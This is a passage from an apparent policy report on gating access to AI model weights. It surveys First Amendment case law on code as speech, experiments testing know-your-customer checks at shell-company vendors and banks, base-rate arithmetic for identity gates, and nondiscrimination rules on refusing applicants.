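The majority opinion was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it took no position on object code. On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the opinion was issued, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a decision about 3D-printed guns, describes it as moot. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein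 (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that the government settled and let Bernstein post his code. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts still cite its reasoning.

### Junger v. Daley

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried about admitting foreign students to the class, since teaching them could count as a deemed export.

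In June 1997 Junger asked the Commerce Department how it would classify his material. According to the Sixth Circuit appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form if it contained controlled software. Junger did not apply for any licences and challenged the rules as a whole.

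The district court ruled against him because it thought the function of encryption code outweighed anything the code expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court considered the code's function relevant to how far the government could regulate it, but not to whether it was speech.

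The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The government had relaxed them in January, after the judges heard the case, so the judges sent the case back to the district court to consider the new version. They also said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the evidence did not show whether it did here. *Junger* therefore established protection for source code in one group of states, but left open how strong that protection is.

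### Code as both expression and tool

Other courts accepted that code might be speech and still let the government restrict it. The State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but refused to let him export source code from it on a disk. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal without deciding whether the code was protected.

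*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Corley had posted its source and object code online, and a copyright law banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that programmers can communicate with one another in either form, but it upheld the ban because it targeted what the program could make a computer do.

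The Third Circuit's case is closer to gated release. Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The law therefore requires an identity gate for a file that anyone can copy. The company now screens visitors to its site and refuses both unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

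In February 2026 the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone who claims its protection must show an expressive use. Defense Distributed lost because it gave too little detail about its files in its complaint. It did not even identify which of the more technical ones were ready to print. The court therefore did not decide whether New Jersey's gate would be lawful if the files were speech.

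Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, whereas *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an explainer in a University of Richmond law journal, called the court's test a new obstacle. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expressiveness. In September, Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026) reported that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. If the justices take the case, their answer will affect the argument over whether model weights are protected speech.

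### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein argues that code counts as speech only when people use it as they use other forms of communication. People generally load weights into a computer, which uses them to respond to whatever the user enters, rather than send them to each other to express ideas. A typical model also contains billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by looking at them. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are instructions to a machine, closer to object code than to the source code in *Bernstein*.

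Mark and Scher (2025) agree about weights in *Governing AI R&D*, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss these in readable languages. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) describe distributing weights as conduct in *Securing the Weights*.

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because a researcher can learn a great deal about a model from them. He borrows the argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a padlock may be to hand someone the padlock and let them take it apart, but this does not make it speech, because every object would then count as speech about itself.

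The comparison with object code is weaker than it looks. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say it refused protection, and the Second Circuit later accepted that object code can carry information between programmers. The claim that nobody can read weights also does not hold for every reader, because researchers who study the inside of models use software to extract information from weights. Two laboratories that exchange weights to check each other's findings would have a better claim to protection under the Third Circuit's test than a company that posts a model for people to run.

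Rozenshtein also concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because players cannot read its object code, and that people may have a right to use AI models for similar reasons. But he argues that most users can get hosted access and do not need the weights. That argument is weak for a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own machines, and weaker still for someone whom the hosted services refuse.

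### The argument for the strictest review

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues that the government has more freedom to regulate algorithms, which are instructions, than weights, which are data. He says a language model's weights represent a large body of human writing, which people chose and decided how the model should learn from. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face the same test as a law aimed at a book.

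He does not think it matters that the numbers are unreadable. Nobody can read the pits in a CD or the encoding of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects music that has no literal meaning. Weights can also carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

The CD comparison is imperfect, as Paradis partly acknowledges. A CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, while a language model produces new text that depends on the question, and the same weights can produce arguments for opposite conclusions. *NetChoice* is also an imperfect precedent, because a social media feed shows readers the posts the company selected, whereas a model does not normally show users its training data.

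The weakest step in the argument is from "weights are speech" to "the strictest test applies". Corley's program was speech for some purposes, but the government could still ban its distribution because of its function. An official who wants to restrict a model because it can find flaws in banking software is also concerned with function, regardless of any political views the model expresses. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against a law that restricted models for their opinions.

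The argument also covers only language models. Paradis assumes that a protein-folding model gets no more protection than scientific data generally receive. A court could accept his whole argument and still uphold a licence requirement for some biological models.

### What this means for a gate

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop a private developer from choosing who gets its weights. An applicant the developer turns away would have to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination. The developer may also have speech rights of its own. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the Constitution protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails. Choosing who may have the weights is a different kind of decision, so a court might not protect it in the same way.

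A gate that the government requires is open to challenge. The outcome would depend on how a court classified the weights and the rule.

| What the court finds | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| Weights are speech, but the rule targets their function | An important interest, and a rule that actually serves it (intermediate scrutiny) |
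| The rule targets particular ideas or subjects | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it (strict scrutiny) |
| The rule requires a licence to speak | Clear criteria and the *Freedman* safeguards, unless the rule only regulates the time, place or manner of speech |
| The government is forbidding a specific publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

More than one row can apply to the same rule. Mark and Scher expect that a law requiring safety tests before release would regulate both function and content, for example when officials check whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon.

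Under intermediate scrutiny, the legality of a gate would depend partly on its practical effect. The Sixth Circuit said the government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce that harm directly. A developer could argue that copies will leak, or that a comparable Chinese model is already free to download. The government could reply that a delay of several months would still be useful. The courts never made a final ruling on this kind of evidence in *Bernstein* or *Junger*, although the leaks of PGP and Netscape's browser would have provided plenty of it.

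A nationality check would have more trouble surviving strict scrutiny. It refuses many harmless foreigners and admits any citizen with bad intentions, so it is poorly matched to the danger. Limiting the rule to exports would not avoid the problem. The Ninth Circuit said in its withdrawn opinion that cutting speakers off from a foreign audience burdens their own right to speak, whatever rights the foreigners have.

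The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations designated as terrorist, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this would help justify restrictions on releasing dangerous models, where the harm is also in the future. But *Holder* concerned help for named organisations, so it supports denying the weights to listed recipients more clearly than it supports a ban on publishing them.

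Forbidding a specific publication is even harder, and a leak can make the order useless. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

The exclusion for published material has so far kept US export rules from facing a test case over open weights. The encryption rules of the 1990s withheld that exclusion from encryption software. If BIS did the same for model weights, a developer who wanted to publish them would have good reason to sue. Cases about hosted access, such as the customer lawsuit over the June 2026 order, may not settle whether weights are protected speech because, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, users never see the weights.

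### A licensing scheme with safeguards

Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (28 October 2026), considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes designing a licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to decide. Vagle argues that any such scheme should include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, but still advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

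Deadlines and judicial review are sensible precautions. If a court later decided that weights were speech, a scheme without them could fail for the same reasons as the encryption rules did in *Bernstein*. The safeguards would be useful even if weights were not speech, since a developer needs to know what it must show and when it will get an answer. Anthropic asked for something similar after the June 2026 order. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

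For weights, the *Freedman* safeguards would require published criteria, a firm deadline and a judge who could overrule the agency. To block a release, officials would have to go to court and prove their case. Some of their evidence might be classified, and some might explain how to misuse the model, so the judge would probably have to hear part of it in private.

The deadline is the hardest part to adapt. *Freedman* puts the burden of delay on the censor, so a developer could expect to publish if officials ran out of time. An agency that finished its tests late could not recall the weights, whereas a state could still stop later screenings of a film. Lawmakers could let a judge grant a short extension when tests had found a specific danger, but an extension that officials could renew indefinitely would recreate the problem in *Bernstein*.

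These safeguards would protect a developer that wants to publish, but they would do little for a researcher to whom the developer itself denies access, because the researcher is not applying for the licence.

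## Whether know-your-customer checks in finance stop criminals

Banks have to ask customers for proof of identity, whereas MIT and Netscape took their applicants' word for who they were. Governments began making banks verify their customers in the 1980s and 1990s, and later extended the duty to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and firms that set up companies. Finance therefore has decades of experience with identity checks, and researchers have run large experiments on them by writing to thousands of firms as would-be customers and recording what the firms offered.

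This duty is usually called know your customer (KYC). The international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, which means disguising criminal income as honest income. Nearly every country has agreed to follow the rules, but each has to write them into its own law, and some have left large gaps.

### From the passport to the suspicion report

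When a furniture importer applies for a business account, the bank first identifies the customer. For a company, this means papers showing its existence and registered address, plus a passport or similar document for a person. The bank then has to find the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. This may not be the director who signs the forms, because some people work as "nominee" directors, lending their names to hundreds of companies without knowing what any of them does.

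El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law*, describe the next steps. The bank compares the names with lists of people it may not serve, asks what the account is for, and rates the risk. A company from a country with little corruption would normally rate low, and one from a country known for bribery would rate higher. Under the FATF's risk-based approach, a high rating should lead to more questions, such as where the owner's money came from.

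Monitoring starts once the account is open and covers what the customer does with it. The importer said it would receive about $20,000 a month from furniture shops. In its third month it receives $900,000 from abroad and transfers almost all of it out the same day. The bank's software flags the payments, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation. If the analyst finds none, the bank reports its suspicion to the country's financial intelligence unit, the office that passes information between banks and the authorities. The bank can also close the account, and the authorities can freeze the money. El Harras and Salahddine call false alarms a key challenge for such monitoring.

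A launderer with a genuine passport and a plausible story can pass the check when opening an account, but every later payment gives the bank another chance to notice the laundering. The initial check and the monitoring of payments therefore need to be evaluated separately, and most of the good evidence is about the initial check.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

In December 2009, Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Investigators traced the company that had hired the plane to its only director, Lu Zhang, who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies for other people had paid her $15 a time to sign documents. This account comes from *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, which adds that the people behind the shipment were still unknown when the book was written. An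 identity check on Lu Zhang would have confirmed that she existed and that her papers were genuine.

The company was a shell company, which has no business of its own but can hold a bank account. Anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are legitimate, but criminals value them too. The blog post *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites a study of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, less often, trusts.

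FATF rules require firms that sell shell companies to establish who the owner is. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms comply. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, mostly in 2011 and 2012, under 21 invented names. No list of such firms existed, so they found them mainly through internet searches. Almost half of the firms were in the United States.

Each email came from a supposed international consultant who wanted to limit taxes and legal liability and keep the matter confidential. The consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Firms that did not reply got a reminder, and firms that ignored the question about documents got a second prompt. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote 33 versions of the text so that firms would not recognise it if they compared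 emails. Once a firm answered, the consultant wrote back that the service was no longer needed.

The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it required certified photo identification, for example a passport copy stamped by a notary. A firm that accepted an ordinary copy was partly compliant, and one that required no photo identification was non-compliant. A firm's emailed answer could differ from what it would do in the end, but in an earlier test Sharman followed 45 firms to the last step before incorporation, and none changed its requirements.

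*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the outcomes of this experiment and of a repeat ten years later. The shares for the outcomes do not quite add up to 100%.

| What happened to the approach | First round | Second round (2020–21) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
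| Firm wanted an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no photo ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the replies offered to sell a company without any identification from the buyer. Among the replies that weren't refusals, the figure was 30%.

For a criminal, the number of attempts needed matters more than the percentage of firms that refuse. Findley and Gullo's team measure this with the "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. It was about 11 in the first round. Even if ten out of eleven firms refuse, an applicant can email all eleven in an afternoon.

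### Why tax havens did better than rich countries

The count was above 25 in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the founders of the FATF. Allred and colleagues also found that tax havens did better in a subset of the data covering 1,639 firms. Among firms that replied, 35.5% of those in tax havens did not ask for certified identification, compared with 51.2% in OECD countries and 55.6% in developing ones.

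American firms did especially badly. They ignored 78% of the emails, probably because many serve only domestic customers. Of the 660 replies, 324 were refusals, 62 asked for some form of photo identification and 274 asked for none. About four in five of the firms willing to sell therefore did not ask for photo identification.

One explanation is pressure from the FATF, whose first blacklist, in 2000, consisted mostly of tax havens. A small island that earns much of its income from registering companies has a strong reason to stay off it. American firms faced little pressure because nobody in the United States regulated them. The firm that hired Lu Zhang had mostly acted within New Zealand law. In a survey after the experiment, about 70% of firms did not know the international standards.

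The experiment is limited evidence about know-your-customer checks, because many of the firms that sold anonymous companies had never been under an effective duty to check anyone. Their failures do not show that checks are useless where firms carry them out. The results for tax havens suggest that outside pressure can get checks put in place, but they do not show how many criminals those checks then keep out.

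Official ratings and a country's laws were both weak guides to how its firms behaved. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's grade for each country on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour, while a broader index of each country's laws explained 17%.

### Warning signs that made little difference

The experiment also tested whether firms looked harder at customers who seemed dangerous. The basic email came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other firms received one of ten variations, assigned at random. Some added information about the international rules, the agency that enforced them, possible penalties, the value of doing the right thing, or the standards of a private certification body, alone or together with an international organisation. One offered extra money. Three changed the customer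 to a US citizen, a government procurement worker from a corruption-prone country, or a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia.

Telling firms about the international rules made no significant difference. When the email falsely claimed that the US tax agency enforced them, significantly fewer American firms offered an anonymous company. Offering extra money reduced the share of firms that asked for proper identification, and so did being American.

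The supposed charity worker received fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, as the rules intend, but also fewer requests for identification. Fewer firms replied to the procurement worker and fewer asked him for proper documents, but the firms that asked for none seemed undeterred. Findley and colleagues suspect that the careful firms dropped out when they saw the warning signs and the careless ones carried on. If they are right, the replies he did get were more likely to come from careless firms because he looked suspicious.

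Tax havens showed a similar pattern. When the email mentioned legal penalties and hinted that the customer would rather not disclose his details, the share of approaches that led to a demand for certified identification fell from 40% to 24%, and the share that got no reply rose from 35% to 45%.

Non-replies are the hardest result to interpret, because a firm that ignored the email may have judged the customer too risky or may never answer foreigners. The researchers later sent a harmless question to the firms that had not replied, and fewer than 5% answered, so most were probably not screening anyone. The sample may also make the industry look better than it is, since firms that advertise online are easier for the authorities to find than firms that rely on personal introductions.

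The second round, in 2020–21, showed no sign of progress. The average number of approaches needed fell from 11 to 10, but the researchers used a new list of firms and warn against reading much into such a small change. Several governments had meanwhile opened public registers of company owners, but nobody verified the entries, and the British register included one for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

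### Banks and their routines

Banks have more to lose than firms that sell companies, so one might expect them to be choosier about their customers. Danske Bank, for instance, received a $2 billion fine for failures at its Estonian branch.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested this by setting up a dozen real companies and sending more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks to ask for accounts. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), explains the design. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles were meant to suggest tax evasion, those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh corruption, and those from Pakistan terrorist financing. Some emails also said that the owner insisted on secrecy. The researchers varied the companies' reported revenues (more than $500,000, $3 million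 or $30 million) to see whether banks would be more accommodating to richer customers. The research assistants used their own names and the emails contained no false statements, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime.

The banks "only marginally differentiated" between risky and harmless companies, if at all. The abstract filed with the data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, is slightly more favorable, describing them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. In both versions, the researchers found no response to the amount of money on offer. They had asked 116 specialists in international political economy to predict the results, and the specialists expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

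According to the draft, banks answered 22.7% of the emails. They more often refused or ignored the Pakistani companies and the customers who demanded secrecy, but the banks that stayed in touch did not check these customers more closely. Under the rules, banks are supposed to apply more scrutiny to riskier customers. Instead, they mostly just decided whether to deal with a customer at all. At its extreme, this becomes de-risking, the refusal of whole groups of customers.

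About a third of the banks that asked for identification did not say that it had to be the owner's. They indicated, explicitly or by implication, that they would accept the passport of the assistant who wrote the email. This is the same problem as in the Lu Zhang case, but at institutions with compliance departments.

Findley and colleagues think routine is a likely explanation. Large banks write standard procedures so that thousands of employees will treat customers alike, and collecting a passport is much easier to standardize than judging whether a customer's story makes sense. In 2021 the FATF's president made the same complaint, accusing most supervisors and compliance officers of taking "a basic tick-box approach". A decade earlier, the British regulator found that more than half of the banks it surveyed skipped the extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the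 customer came from a respectable family.

A bank that offers an account by email has not yet opened it, and might ask harder questions before the first payment. The experiment also ended before monitoring could begin, so its results would not show whether a bank that welcomed the Pakistani company would have frozen its account a month later.

### Counting the money that authorities seize

Another measure of the system is how much criminal money it catches. The best-known figures come from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) gives an estimate equal to 2.7% of the world's output in 2009. UN News (2011) reported that authorities seized or froze "much less than one per cent" of illicit flows. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, put the figure from the same study at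 about 0.2%.

According to the summary of UNODC's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting From Drug Trafficking* (2011), the agency reached its total by reviewing earlier studies. Any errors in those studies carried over into the new figure. Global Initiative (2011) introduced the report to readers interested in organised crime and advised them to treat the amounts with caution.

Ronald Pol was even more pessimistic in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), asking in the subtitle whether the policy is the world's least effective. According to figures quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal income each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar taken from criminals.

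Pol calls this a "broad brush" calculation and says in the abstract, reproduced in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings "cannot be definitive". It is still hard to dispute that authorities recover very little, because the seizure rate would be only 1% even if criminals earned a tenth of what Pol assumes. The ratio of costs to recoveries is less certain because it also depends on the $300 billion estimate, which covers the whole anti-money-laundering system and not just identity checks on new customers.

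The more serious objection is to the measure. In an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol used the share of criminal money seized as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. This is a particularly poor measure of how well checks keep criminals out, because a bank that turned away every launderer would add nothing to the amount seized. Seizures also depend on police, prosecutors and courts, who may do little with a good report from a bank or recover large sums without one.

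### What seizures leave out

Defenders of KYC can point to three benefits that seizure figures don't measure. Some people may give up a crime because they could not safely spend the proceeds. Others go ahead but pay more to hide the money, which makes the crime less profitable. A bank's records may also help convict someone years later, even if the money is gone.

Some evidence supports the second benefit. Criminals use shell companies and hired directors because they can't bank safely under their own names, so the checks do burden them. The offshore results suggest that firmer enforcement adds to this burden, since a customer had to approach more than 25 firms there, compared with about 10 in the OECD. But the burden looks small beside the sums at stake. Lu Zhang charged $15, and a corrupt minister with $50 million to hide would not be deterred by having to send 15 more emails.

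KYC could still deter many minor offenders while hardly affecting professionals. Someone who has stolen $5,000 may not know that firms sell anonymous companies, or may find the price too high for that amount. This would resemble the encryption gates, which held back people with little interest in getting past them. The experiments cannot confirm it, because the researchers counted firms' answers and did not observe any criminals.

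Investigators can use customer records to follow money to a person only if the records name the real owner. If they name a nominee, the trail ends there, as it did in Auckland. The records are also useful only if someone acts on them. In 2020, journalists published leaked reports that banks had sent to the US Treasury about their own customers. Findley and colleagues cite the leak in their draft as a reason to worry about whether the rules keep dirty money out.

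Nobody can observe the crimes that KYC prevented, and launderers hide what they do. In 2022, Findley and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether the system had reduced money laundering or the crimes behind it. Deterrence is a good reason not to treat Pol's 0.1% as the system's whole effect, but it doesn't justify assuming that the effect is large.

### Forged documents and artificial faces

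Many checks now take place online. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the two faces and looks for signs of a live person. El Harras and Salahddine, whose review covers research from 2020 to 2024, report that remote checks and biometrics have made KYC simpler. Remote checks also help fraudsters, who no longer have to hand a fake passport to a bank clerk.

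*Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (Kubam, 2024) describes the main threats: image generators that can produce identity cards closely following a real template, and face-swapping software that can put another person's face on a video. Older checks, which look for a poor copy or the wrong layout, may miss both.

Kubam proposes a system that combines several kinds of check and sends doubtful cases to a human. In tests it caught 91.3% of artificial faces and classified 96.1% of documents correctly. Kubam is an independent researcher and was testing his own design. The document score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that approved every card would have been right 83% of the time on the test set of 50,000 genuine cards and 10,000 fakes. Such results also date quickly, because forgers can use new image generators as soon as they appear.

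A developer with few applicants can check them more cheaply by phone than with better software. If a request comes from a university laboratory, the developer can ring the university on its published number and ask to speak to the applicant. A bank that opens thousands of accounts a day would find this slow. Neither method helps against a genuine employee who is applying on someone else's behalf.

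### A million applicants

When criminals are rare, most of the people refused by even an accurate check are innocent. The following figures illustrate this and do not describe any real bank or AI company.

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. An identity check that flags 90% of the malicious applicants and 1% of the legitimate ones would refuse 90 malicious applicants and 9,999 legitimate ones.

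| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Admitted | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The gate turns away 111 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops. It still reduces the share of malicious users, from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 99,000 admitted users. Whether this is worth wrongly refusing 9,999 people depends on what the malicious users could do with access and how much those people need it.

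A second review of each refusal would clear many of the innocent people who were turned away. But at half an hour per case, reviewing all 10,089 would take about 5,000 hours, or close to three years of work for one person. The reviewer would also have to find the 90 malicious people among those cases, and would probably approve some of them by mistake.

Repeated attempts weaken the gate further. If the 90 refused applicants each try again with the same odds, nine more get in. Someone who can make seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of passing at least once. The Dodgy Shopping Count is based on this arithmetic. A gate therefore needs some way to recognise people who have already failed.

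The same check performs much better on a small, riskier group. If 10 out of 1,000 applicants are malicious, it refuses nine of them and about ten legitimate people, so nearly half the refusals are correct. A gate on something that only specialists want, such as the weights of a model trained on data about dangerous pathogens, might resemble this case, while a gate on a popular chatbot would be closer to the first example.

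### From bank accounts to files

The bank in the first example could still notice odd payments by the ten malicious customers it admitted and close their accounts, and the authorities could freeze whatever money remained. A developer that had given the same ten people model weights could not see how they used them or withdraw their access. Any of the ten could also pass a copy to the 90 who were refused, so a gate that detected 90% of malicious applicants might protect against almost none of them.

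Banks check a customer's identity and then monitor the account. A developer can monitor how customers use a model it hosts, but not how they use weights they have downloaded. A developer that cites banking as a model for identity checks on downloads is therefore copying only the part that performed poorly in the experiments, without the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes.

The search for the beneficial owner does apply to model weights, since a respectable laboratory might request weights that a partner or sponsor intends to use. The developer would need to ask who will run the model, on whose computers and with whose money, and verify the answers, because a copy of the signing professor's passport would not show any of this.

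In other respects a developer is better placed than the firms in the experiments. A firm that sells shell companies earns a fee from every customer it accepts, whereas a developer that shares weights free of charge for research gains little from one more recipient and has a reputation to lose. The developer can also keep a record of whom it refused. A criminal who couldn't get a shell company from ten firms could try an eleventh, but a model that only one developer holds has no other supplier until the developer first transfers the weights.

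## Nondiscrimination rules and the people identity checks exclude

When only one developer holds a model, an honest applicant it rejects cannot get that model anywhere else. Several rules limit refusals that are based on who the applicant is, but each covers only some kinds of refusal.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Definition and Open Source AI Definition | Anyone who wants to call a release "open source" | Terms that exclude people or uses |
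| 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, a US immigration statute | Employers with more than three workers | Hiring and firing by citizenship status or national origin |
| Section 1981, a US civil rights statute | Companies, individuals and public bodies | Refusing contracts because of race or foreign citizenship |
| EU Geo-blocking Regulation | Traders with customers in the EU | Different terms by nationality, residence or place of business |
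| General Agreement on Trade in Services | Governments in the World Trade Organization | Worse treatment of services and suppliers from other members |

### What an open-source licence can exclude

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, sets ten conditions for a licence in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Under clause 5, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group, so one that excluded Iranians would fail. Under clause 6, it must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, so one that excluded weapons research would fail. Even a ban on hacking fails, according to Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017).

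Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, explained clause 5 in a chapter reposted by Biblioweb. The University of California, Berkeley, had released a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens sympathised with the aim, but the ban remained after apartheid ended, and people who had built on the program still had to pass on the same restriction.

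The Open Source Initiative applies similar reasoning to export controls. A licence may warn users that they must obey export law, but may not include the law's restrictions among its own terms. Restrictions written into the licence would still exclude people in a sanctioned country after the government lifted the sanctions, whereas a warning would not.

These clauses govern the licence, not whom the developer sends the file to. A developer could vet forty laboratories and give them weights under an open-source licence. But clause 1 lets every recipient pass the file on, and clause 7 gives each new holder the same rights without a further agreement, so any of the forty could post the weights immediately. An open-source licence therefore lets the developer choose the first recipients but not restrict access after that.

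The Open Source Initiative later wrote a separate Open Source AI Definition, which covers weights explicitly. It requires that people be able to use the system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", so it conflicts with gated release more directly. It also requires the developer to publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

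Few commercial models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A presentation for the OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Llama, Mixtral and Granite among those that don't. A model whose training data is secret already fails the definition, so adding an identity check wouldn't change its status. The Initiative also can't fine developers for misusing the term. Meta has called its Llama models open source even though some of their licences exclude users in certain regions.

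### Hiring people who will see controlled technology

Employers that discriminate can face penalties. Section 1324b, as printed in the Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), bans discrimination by national origin in hiring and firing. It also bans discrimination by citizenship status, but only against "protected individuals": US citizens and nationals, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. An employer may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner, and may discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

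*How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), Justice Department guidance first issued in 2023, points out that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. Some employers have assumed that they do. The rules limit who may see certain technology without a licence, and "US persons", a larger group than many employers think, need no licence when they work for American companies.

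| Worker | Protected against citizenship discrimination in hiring? | Needs a licence to see controlled technology? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No |
| Green-card holder | Usually, but can lose protection by not applying for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | No |
| Person on a temporary work visa | No | Perhaps, depending on nationality and the technology |

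An employer with controlled technology has a good reason to ask about citizenship, since showing a design to a new engineer may be a deemed export. Every American employer must also confirm on Form I-9 that new staff may work in the country. The employee chooses which documents to show from an official list. A driving licence and a Social Security card are enough, and neither has to prove citizenship. But an employer that insists on a green card for this check, to settle the export question at the same time, may be breaking § 1324b.

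The Justice Department advises employers to keep two checks separate. For Form I-9, the employer accepts whichever valid documents the engineer chooses. Only if the job involves controlled technology does the employer also ask for proof of status, explain why, and store those documents apart from the I-9 papers. The engineer may have to show the same card twice, but employees whose jobs don't involve controlled technology go through only the first check.

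General Motors combined the two checks from at least July 2019 to May 2021. It also required green-card holders to show a current foreign passport before starting work. The company didn't need the passport for export purposes, because green-card holders are US persons whatever their nationality. According to the Justice Department, General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000, separate the checks and drop the passport requirement.

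Four months later, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 SpaceX had discouraged and rejected refugees and people with asylum, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs in the case included cooks, baristas and dishwashers. A refugee would have needed no licence even to work on rockets, which are sensitive technology.

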